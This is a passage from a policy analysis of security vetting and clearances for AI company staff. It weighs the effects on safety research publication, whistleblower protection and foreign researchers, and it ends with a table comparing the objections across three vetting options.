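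People with access to the most sensitive intelligence programs must submit related writing to the government for review before they publish it, even after they leave their jobs. A similar rule at AI companies could delay safety papers as well as papers that reveal valuable methods. Academics who test whether a model behaves dangerously might not get the details they need. The leading companies already keep many training methods private, so the loss to science would be largest in the research they still share.

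Government vetting would give employees who report dangers more to lose. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI warned him after he sent board members a memo about its poor security. It fired him in 2024, and he says the stated reason was a document he had sent to outside researchers. OpenAI has denied that his warnings about security led to the firing. In a similar dispute, an engineer with a clearance could lose it and be barred from the same work at any company that required one.

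The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protection for current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of AI law or a company's failure to respond to certain dangers. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). California already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks from frontier models.

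Protecting employees from retaliation by their employer may not be enough once the government controls their access. A company could say it had to remove an engineer because an agency had suspended the engineer's clearance, and a court might refuse to examine the agency's reasons. Federal law forbids officials to take away a clearance as punishment for a lawful disclosure, but agencies and inspectors general, not courts, handle most complaints. Congress could make it safer for AI employees to report dangers by letting them go directly to its committees and an inspector general, and by requiring an outside review before anyone suspends their access.

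Lighter proposals carry a smaller version of this risk. S. 5601 would require companies to report insider threats, and an overcautious company might treat an employee who talked to a journalist as one. The Pentagon's rules could prevent this by excluding lawful reports of safety problems from the definition of an insider threat.

### Which objections depend on the kind of vetting

Concerns about discrimination, government pressure and the treatment of whistleblowers apply to every proposal to some degree. Only ordinary clearances require citizenship and months of waiting, and they would also make limits on publication much more likely. Supporters of a government records check can therefore avoid several objections by keeping it separate from the clearance system, but they would still need to give rejected employees a fair appeal.

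| Objection | Reporting by companies | Government records check | Full clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing foreign researchers | Small, unless companies hire fewer foreigners to avoid scrutiny | Moderate; noncitizens could still qualify | Severe; most noncitizens could not qualify |
| Discrimination | Indirect, through how companies respond | Direct; secret evidence would make mistakes hard to correct | Direct; courts rarely review the reasons |
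| Government leverage | Mostly through contracts | Moderate; an agency could delay checks or give bad advice | Severe; an agency could stop someone's work |
| Less publication | Little | Little | Likely, if classification or review before publication followed |
| Fewer internal warnings | Possible, if companies treat critics as threats | Possible, if employees fear a bad recommendation | Serious, because critics could lose access across the industry |
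| Slower hiring | None | Probably short, if the check is narrow | About eight months for Top Secret on current averages |
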